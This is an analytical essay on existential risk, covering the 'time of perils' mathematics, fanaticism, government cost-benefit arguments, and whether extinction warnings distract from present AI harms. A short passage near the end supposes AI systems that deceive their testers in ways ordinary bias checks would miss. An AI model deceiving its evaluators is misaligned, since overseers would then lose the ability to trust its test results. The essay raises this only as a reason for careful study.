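Advocates who think existential risk is high have to explain why it won't stay high. They usually say that humanity is passing through a "time of perils", an idea often credited to the astronomer Carl Sagan. On this hypothesis, new technology has made the risk high, but if humanity learns to control that technology, the risk will become very low and stay there.

Suppose the dangerous period lasts N centuries, including this one, and let S be the expected value of the safe period that follows. In *High risk, low reward*, the value of cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is:

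f × v × [1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × S

The first part is at most f × v. The second can be huge, but it shrinks quickly as N grows, because humanity has to survive all the other dangerous centuries too. The table shows the value of a 10% cut, measured in centuries like the present one, if the risk is 20% a century until the danger passes.

| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 |
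|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 27 | 3 |

The case that reducing existential risk has vast value depends on the period of danger being short and the risk afterwards being very low. Someone who faces a 20% daily chance of death for a weekend, with a long life to follow, should put almost everything into surviving the weekend. If the same daily risk lasted a year, they would almost certainly die, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

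Advocates give several reasons to expect this. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, for example by acting more like a single community. *High risk, low reward* replies that many countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so uniting them would increase each government's stake in preventing extinction at most twentyfold. This is a useful check on a vague hope, but a government that cared twenty times as much might reduce risk by a factor of more than twenty.

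Leopold Aschenbrenner offers a more precise argument, based on a model of economic growth. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose, so they spend a larger share of their income on safety. Under some conditions, this spending drives the risk towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments, but notes that consumption is the source of risk in the model, whereas advocates mostly fear new technology. The model also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, although each country would rather leave the cost to others.

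Settling other planets would help against asteroids and eruptions, but those make up very little of the total risk Ord estimates. A hostile AI or a deliberately spread disease might well reach Mars. Settlements many light years apart would offer better protection, but not for thousands of years.

The paper's case against the time of perils is incomplete because it leaves out the argument many advocates would put first, that advanced AI could manage all the other risks. Still, that argument depends on AI being safe itself as well as removing the other risks, and AI accounts for more than half of Ord's estimate of total existential risk.

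### How much a modest chance of safety is worth

Bentham's Bulldog (2025), a pseudonymous blogger, argues in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* that a critic can doubt the time of perils without being certain that it is false. This is the post's main reply to Thorstad. The blogger imagines a 10% chance that near-zero risk is possible, and a 10% chance that humanity, once saved from one catastrophe, would avoid others for long enough to reach it. Preventing the catastrophe would then be worth about a hundredth of what it would be if survival guaranteed a safe future, which is usually still an astronomical amount if the original value was astronomical.

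The biosecurity programme shows how strong this reply is even without assuming an astronomical population. Suppose total risk is 20% a century, with some chance that it falls to 0.01% after two centuries, which would give humanity an expected future of about a million years. Otherwise it stays at 20% forever. The table gives the cost per life-year of cutting biological risk by 1% in this century only.

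| Chance that risk falls after two centuries | Cost if biological risk is 2% | Cost if biological risk is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $250 | $50,000 |
| 0.1% | $96 | $19,000 |
| 1% | $15 | $2,900 |
| 10% | $1.55 | $310 |
| 100% | 16 cents | $31 |

If biological risk is 2%, a 1 in 1,000 chance of lasting safety is enough for the programme to match the global health benchmark of $100. This is a serious problem for Thorstad's conclusion, because doubts about wisdom, growth and space settlement can hardly justify more than 99.9% confidence that risk will stay high. But if biological risk is 0.01%, the programme needs about a 31% chance of lasting safety to match the benchmark. The result therefore still depends heavily on the size of the biological risk and on the assumption that $250 billion would cut it by 1%.

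A reader who commented on the blogger's post pointed out that the argument began with dangerous technology and a large future, but now also depends on a technology that can remove almost all other risks. The reader thought many donors would find this version much less attractive, and complained that almost no serious cost estimates account for these complications. It is fair to expect such estimates from people who claim to compare causes by calculation.

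### Tiny chances of vast futures

In a post that goes much further than the table, Bentham's Bulldog takes an estimate that the future could hold 10⁵² happy people, gives it a 0.01% chance of being right, and concludes that lowering extinction risk by 10⁻²⁰ would add 10²⁸ lives in expectation.

The objection to multiplying value by probability is that a large enough prize can justify a gamble however unlikely it is to succeed. Philosophers call accepting this result "fanaticism". A donor might, for example, have to choose between saving a million people for certain and taking a 10⁻²⁰ chance of creating 10²⁸ happy lives. The gamble is worth 100 million lives in expectation, a hundred times as many as the certain option. But if all 8 billion people on Earth took such a gamble independently, the chance of even one success would be less than one in 10 billion.

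Some philosophers would ignore probabilities as small as 10⁻²⁰. They then have to say where the cut-off lies, and why a risk just below it should count for nothing when a million such risks together might be serious. Counting such small probabilities is also a problem, because someone has to estimate them. Nobody can tell whether a real programme lowers extinction risk by 10⁻²⁰, raises it by the same amount or has no effect.

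Appealing to infinite value doesn't settle what a reduction in risk is worth. Bentham's Bulldog argues that any chance of infinitely many happy lives gives survival infinite expected value. Another reader replied that if one choice has some chance of an infinite payoff, so do all the others. Every option then has infinite expected value, so comparing expected values can't show which to choose.

Ord himself suggested that this line of criticism might be stronger than Thorstad's. He thought the advocates' estimates were roughly right as averages, but noted that much of the average comes from the extreme end of the range. In such cases, he wrote, there is a decent argument against comparing options by their averages.

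The objection is weaker when the probabilities are moderate. If biological risk is 2%, the $250 billion programme has a 1 in 5,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe this century, and people wear seat belts to guard against smaller risks. A 10% chance of lasting safety is not tiny either. A donor who gives a few thousand dollars has a far smaller chance of making the difference, but so does someone who votes or helps to pay for a flood barrier.

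### The case without the distant future

Governments can justify a good deal of prevention without settling any of this. Shulman and Thornley (2024), in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, object that the longtermist argument "overshoots". If the loss of future generations outweighs everything else, a government should cut pensions and medical care to buy tiny reductions in extinction risk, and voters would never accept that. They propose ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead, which American agencies already use for road safety and pollution.

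They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Combining Ord's figures of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war gives a risk of about 17% over a century, or 1.85% over a decade. An American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years is then about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

They estimate that a package of measures against all three dangers would cost less than $400 billion over the decade, and assume that it would lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit to the United States follows in three steps:

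- The package saves an expected 181,500 American lives.
- At $7 million per life, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- Because the benefit may arrive only after ten years, they discount it at 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion.

About 80% of this benefit goes to people who are already alive, so the package passes the test even if future generations count for nothing. Thorstad's three corrections hardly affect this argument, because it doesn't depend on how long humanity lasts. Higher risk also strengthens the case here, because it puts more living people in danger.

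The weak point is the assumed risk reduction of 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine a large set of worlds like ours, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They call that a low bar, but to meet it the package would have to remove about a twentieth of the risk. If the risk is ten times lower and the package still removes a twentieth of it, the benefit falls to about $65 billion, far below the cost. They also assume that a full-scale nuclear war would kill 5 billion people, a figure that depends on the disputed estimates of soot.

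Their argument about ordinary pandemics is much more secure because it doesn't depend on a forecast of extinction. By one estimate, Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If a pandemic that bad has a 1% chance of happening each year, lowering the chance to 0.8% is worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the pandemic measures in the package would cost.

Even longtermists, they argue, should ask governments for no more than this, plus whatever citizens will pay out of concern for future generations. If Americans were willing to give an average of $5 a year, that would provide $1.65 billion a year for projects such as refuges, which do little for people alive today. They think this spending would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a far more expensive programme, because the best measures come first and each one leaves less risk for the next to remove. If one measure halves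 the chance of an outbreak and another halves the chance that an outbreak becomes a catastrophe, whichever is adopted first removes half of the original risk and the other removes only a quarter.

A package that passes a government's test may not be the best use of a donor's money. This one would cost about $2.2 million for each American life it saved. Counting lives worldwide, cutting the chance of losing 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points saves an expected 5 million lives, at $80,000 each. That is cheap by the standards of American road safety, but 16 times what GiveWell estimated for malaria nets. If the package cut the risk by 0.5 points, which Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, it would still cost $16,000 per life. A donor who wants to put existential risk ahead of global health therefore needs to find a cheaper measure than the whole package, or to count the lives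 of people not yet born.

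## Whether talk of extinction draws attention from other harms

Some critics object less to the cost of reducing existential risk than to the effect of talking about it. They argue that warnings of extinction distract people from harms that are already happening. The argument has four premises:

1. People, newspapers and governments can pay attention to only so much.
2. Extinction warnings take a share of that attention.
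3. That share comes from present harms.
4. The present harms deserved it more.

Extinction warnings could reduce newspaper coverage of other harms without changing what the public worries about, what foundations fund or what laws parliaments pass, so each of these effects needs separate evidence.

### The debate of autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 revived the argument. Forlini (2026) reports that his post warning that AI could kill everyone had more than 150 million views two days later. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares this with earlier resignations over safety. Jan Leike's very similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million in 48 hours. Politicians also reacted faster to Coxon. Within about two days, Senator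 Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" and a former British Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence.

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, thinks that people should obviously worry about an apocalypse but that the subject is "stealing all the attention". He told Mills (2026), in *Wharton's Mollick*, that he wanted governments to encourage companies to use AI to help workers instead of replacing them, and to think harder about AI in schools and health care. He fears that if the panic is about everybody dying, nobody will be able to discuss anything else.

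The science writer Philip Ball makes a more political case in Prospect. He lists present harms including stolen intellectual property, lost jobs, energy-hungry data centres and the hidden human labour behind AI's data. He worries most about the power that society's infatuation with AI gives to the industry. He quotes Jack Stilgoe, a science policy expert at University College London, who thinks that regulating "a future fantasy" means giving up on governing the technology that exists.

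Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) notes that critics also suspect the companies of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations and invite regulation that would favour them. This is a poor explanation of Coxon's own warning, because he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested. Giving up those shares is evidence that he was sincere, but it is not evidence that Anthropic is.

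Neither Mollick nor Ball shows that coverage of jobs or data centres fell after Coxon's post. Data centres were already getting plenty of attention. Lichtenberg cites a survey in which 77% of respondents worried that electricity prices would rise, and reports that the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania had moved over the summer to pause or restrict data centres. He suggests that this anger prepared the public to listen to Coxon. If so, concern about a present harm helped the extinction warning spread.

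He also offers a less flattering explanation, the "availability cascade", in which a belief seems more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience doesn't show whether he is right.

Someone could test Mollick's claim by counting news stories, but they would need to compare the number on each subject as well as its share of the total. Suppose newspapers publish 100 stories a week about AI, 10 of them about extinction, and that after a famous resignation they publish 200, 60 of them about extinction. The share of stories about other AI topics falls from 90% to 70%, but their number rises from 90 to 140.

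### What people worry about

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) provides the best evidence on public concern. It reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Depending on their group, participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. Everyone then rated what AI could do. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter.

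The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the average rating, compared with the control group.

| What participants rated | Study 1 (US) | Study 2 (UK and US) | Study 3 (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | not measured | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not measured | +0.12 (not significant) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not measured | +0.36 (not significant) | +0.07 (not significant) |
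| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not measured | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (not significant) |

The results marked "not significant" could easily be due to chance after correcting for the number of tests. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, and at the usual threshold three or four would seem to be confirmed by chance.

Only the fall of 0.42 supports the distraction argument. It narrowly missed statistical significance, and the larger third study did not replicate it. But the third study had no British participants, so it can't rule out a small effect in Britain. Every group in the third study rated immediate harms from AI as more likely than existential ones.

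The experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people dismiss bias or job losses, but weaker evidence about whether it draws attention from those harms. Participants saw a few headlines and answered immediately, so the experiments didn't test the effect of weeks of alarming news. Participants could also rate every danger highly, whereas an editor cannot put every story on the front page.

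Psychologists have studied a similar question about climate change. The "finite pool of worry" hypothesis holds that people have a limited capacity for worry, so a new fear displaces an old one. Covid-19 was an unusually severe test of this hypothesis. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, during lockdown. On three of four measures, respondents took climate change just as seriously the second time. On the fourth, the perceived threat to themselves and their families, the average fell by only 0.1 on a five-point scale.

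The share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% in the year before the Covid-19 pandemic to 0.064% in its first six months. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) found the same pattern in the United States, Italy and China. As worry about Covid-19 rose, attention to climate change fell but worry about it did not.

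These findings support the premise that attention is limited, but not the stronger claim that worry is limited too. Other studies disagree about whether worry is limited, and *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* describes the evidence as mixed. Losing attention might also make a problem seem less important later. In experiments described by CU Boulder (2020), people who briefly focused on an environmental risk found it more frightening and more worth reducing. Someone who hears only about extinction for years might therefore come to care less about biased hiring software, even if a month of such news had no effect.

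AI experts, at least, worry about a range of dangers rather than fixating on one. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose the three kinds of AI risk that most concerned them for the years up to 2030. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, at only 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power at 23.5% and disinformation at 22.1%. The short time horizon will have favoured nearer harms.

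### Summits, newspapers and laws

Critics have a better case about who sets the agenda. In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) argue that English-language news coverage in 2023 amplified catastrophic scenarios, and that Britain's AI Safety Summit and the G7's Hiroshima process gave priority to speculative risks. They reviewed 167 papers on the harms of large AI models and sorted the harms into 14 categories, from discrimination to environmental damage. They contend that these harms fall mostly on marginalised communities, who have little say in how governments regulate AI.

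Their review shows that the summits had plenty of research on present harms to discuss. It does not measure how much attention those harms would have received if nobody had mentioned extinction. The summits might have discussed data workers' pay, for example, but they might not have been held at all without the fear of catastrophe.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, made the most careful attempt to test the distraction argument. They identified four effects that critics attribute to talk of extinction: more hype and investment, more influence for technology executives, companies steering debate towards the future, and politicians legislating for the future. For each, they asked whether it happens, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from other harms.

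Swoboda and colleagues found most of these links weak. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. Executives have long dominated policy debates in other industries, where they usually play risks down. They point out that California's governor signed bills on deepfakes in 2024 but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. They defend the British summit's emphasis by comparing it to climate summits, which focus on warming rather than habitat loss.

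The defence of the summit is not very strong, because AI companies buy labour and data all over the world, so present harms need international discussion too. California has since passed a law on the largest developers, which took effect in January 2026, so the veto is no longer evidence that politicians ignore catastrophic risk. One of the paper's seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. That doesn't refute the argument, but it is a reason to want independent figures.

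Still, legislators seem able to deal with both kinds of harm. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans some current practices, such as social scoring, and also sets duties for the most powerful general-purpose models. Britain's House of Lords leaned more toward the critics. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, it called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and insisted that they must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers such as cyberattacks and child abuse material. Parliamentary time is short, so a bill on jobs or privacy may have lost its place to one on extinction, but nobody has produced a clear example.

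### Money and the claim of neglect

Budgets are easier to compare than attention, although the available figures come from different years and cover different things.

| Spending | Period | Amount per year |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's grants for AI safety | 2023 | about $46 million |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | mid-2020s | about £66 million |
| Humanity AI, a group of ten foundations | five years, announced in 2025 | $100 million on average |
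| International aid for health | 2025 | about $39 billion |

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, has been the largest donor to work on existential risk. Humanity AI will pay for work on how AI affects jobs, education, democracy and culture, most of which concerns present harms. The AI Security Institute studies both catastrophic risks and ordinary crime. The table leaves out AI companies' own spending on safety because they rarely publish comparable figures.

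On these figures, spending on extinction risk cannot have taken much money from global health. Even if Open Philanthropy's grants for AI safety had grown tenfold since 2023, they would equal little more than 1% of health aid. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre in Seattle, estimated that health aid fell by more than $10 billion between 2024 and 2025. Governments were cutting foreign aid and did not move the money to AI safety.

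Within a single foundation, though, causes do compete for money. Open Philanthropy also funds malaria nets and other health programmes, so a dollar it gives to AI safety is one it could have spent on them. Donors who follow effective altruism face the same choice. The objection therefore applies most strongly to the people who have thought hardest about it, and they would answer with the comparisons of value per dollar discussed in the previous section.

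Advocates have traditionally claimed that existential risk is the neglected subject. Bostrom complained in 2002 that scholars had written more about the habits of the dung fly than about existential risk. Schuster and Woods dispute this with their own count of papers. Any such count depends on which papers qualify. A search for "human extinction" would miss most of the research on nuclear winter, asteroids and epidemics, which bears directly on whether humanity could die out. Counting all research on war, disease and climate would make the field look enormous but include much that has nothing to do with extinction.

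A count of AI research is also hard to interpret. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory found about 30,000 papers on AI safety from 2017 to 2022. That is a large number but only about 2% of all AI papers, and many of the safety papers concern the everyday reliability of today's systems.

Bostrom's complaint was reasonable about the study of extinction as a subject in its own right, and it is still reasonable about particular hazards, such as very large eruptions. It no longer describes public debate about AI. But a famous subject can still be neglected in practice, because public attention, even a post with 150 million views, does not by itself fund safety tests.

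### When the same measures help with both

Even if extinction warnings take attention from present harms, this is a loss only if the attention would have done more good there. Advocates often reply that there is no need to choose, because the same measures help with both. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that AI's present effects on society and politics could themselves make other existential risks worse.

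The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a good example of how people worried about extinction and people worried about other harms can benefit from the same measures. Better isolation of OpenAI's test systems would have protected Hugging Face, and the same isolation would be essential for testing a much more dangerous system. A legal duty to report such incidents would help both the companies that might be attacked next and the researchers who want to know whether developers are losing control.

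Some measures do compete. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of cleaning a model's training data, which can reduce biased or abusive output but might seem useless to someone who mainly fears a system with dangerous goals. A regulator with ten inspectors has to decide how many will check hiring software for discrimination and how many will look for signs of deception in the newest models. The two jobs require different skills and benefit different people.

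Critics can also use the overlap to argue that there may be no need to talk about extinction, if careful design, sensible regulation and protection against misuse would prevent an AI catastrophe anyway. Swoboda and colleagues answer that planners may have to study the extreme scenarios to learn which human mistakes matter most. This is right for a system that deceives its testers, since ordinary checks for bias would not reveal the deception. It is less convincing for most cyberattacks, because companies have enough reason to improve their defences without considering extinction.

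### Fatalism

Pinker thinks the greatest danger of doomsday talk is that people will give up. In his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, and in an essay adapted from it, he asks why anyone would make sacrifices to reduce risks if humanity is finished regardless. He cites a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Most respondents who thought our way of life would probably end within a century agreed that the outlook was so bad that people should focus on protecting themselves and their families.

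The survey results are less bleak than this suggests. In *Public perceptions of future threats to humanity and different societal responses*, Randle and Eckersley (2015) report that about half of respondents agreed with that statement, but almost 80% agreed that people need to transform their worldview and way of life to create a better future. At least a quarter must therefore have agreed with both, which is consistent with wanting to protect one's family and also wanting the world to change. The survey recorded what people agreed with, not what they did, and it cannot show whether gloom caused the wish to look inwards.

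Advocates of existential risk reduction can't have caused much of the public's pessimism about humanity's survival. The University of Wollongong's *Many fear the worst for humanity* reports that 39% of respondents put the chance of humanity being wiped out at 30% or more. When the survey was done in 2013, the field consisted of a few small institutes that most of the public had never heard of.

Torres replies to Pinker almost line by line in *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"*. Pinker complains that few writers on technological risk think about the psychological effects of their warnings. Torres answers that Bostrom warned against wallowing in gloom in one of the field's founding papers, and that others, including Ord, have written about "existential hope", a sense of how well things could go. Pinker also cites the journalist Gregg Easterbrook's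 claim that fear of collapse is a major reason Americans are not happier, but Torres finds no evidence for it.

Torres adds that fear can motivate people, and describes being drawn into the field by it. One researcher's career is a poor guide to how the public reacts, because people paralysed by fear of the subject don't go on to research it. Torres is right that Pinker has not shown that warnings make people passive, but offers no good evidence that they spur the public to act. Testing this would require following people for months after they heard a warning and recording whether they voted, gave money or did nothing.

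The action a warning calls for probably matters a good deal. Forlini complains that Coxon's post left the public anxious and "unsure what to do next". A warning about mirror bacteria comes with a specific request to a small number of laboratories, but most people who read that AI might kill them by 2030 can only press their representatives to act. Coxon's post was more alarming than practical.

### False alarms and emergency powers

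Pinker also argues that false alarms can themselves be catastrophic. He blames the nuclear arms race of the 1960s on fear of a nonexistent "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq partly because Saddam Hussein might have been developing nuclear weapons. President Bush argued that the country could not wait for final proof, because that proof might come as a mushroom cloud.

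The Iraq case should worry advocates because the reasoning for the war resembles theirs. They too argue that some disasters allow no second chance, so people have to act before the evidence is complete. This is sometimes true, but acting early also removes the usual protection against a mistaken war or a bad law, which is to wait for proof that it is necessary.

Pinker's other example is the "Y2K bug", the fear that computers would fail when the year 2000 arrived. Companies and governments spent about $100 billion to prevent this, but Pinker notes that many countries and small businesses did little and had no serious problems. Torres replies that there were legitimate concerns, and cites a report that lessons from the repairs helped American financial markets to reopen quickly after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The countries and businesses that did little are better evidence, and they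 suggest that much of the money was wasted. The comparison is imperfect, because they may have relied less on old software or received repaired programs from suppliers elsewhere.

In a 2023 article in *Global Policy*, Tom Hobson and Olaf Corry worry more about power than waste. They warn that treating humanity's survival as a matter of security could justify exceptional measures and strengthen whoever claims to speak for humanity. National governments already use emergencies this way. In March 2020, Hungary's parliament let Viktor Orbán's government rule by decree because of Covid-19, with no fixed end date. Parliament withdrew that power in June, but further states of emergency followed, including one that the government justified by the war in Ukraine.

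An emergency that concerns all future generations would be even harder to declare over. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) describes a hypothetical form of extreme prevention in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, so that officials can stop anyone who starts to build a weapon capable of destroying civilisation. Bostrom did not recommend introducing this system, and he recognised that a tyranny could use it. But if preventing extinction outweighs everything else, it is hard to say which liberties a government would have to respect.

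So far, governments have responded to warnings about AI with disclosure laws and a voluntary accord, which suggests that they are more likely to do too little than to seize emergency powers. Sky surveys, sewage monitoring and stocks of respirators don't require such powers. A worldwide halt to training the most powerful AI systems is a harder case, because governments would have to inspect data centres in every country that has them, perhaps for decades, and somebody would have to decide when it was safe to end the halt.
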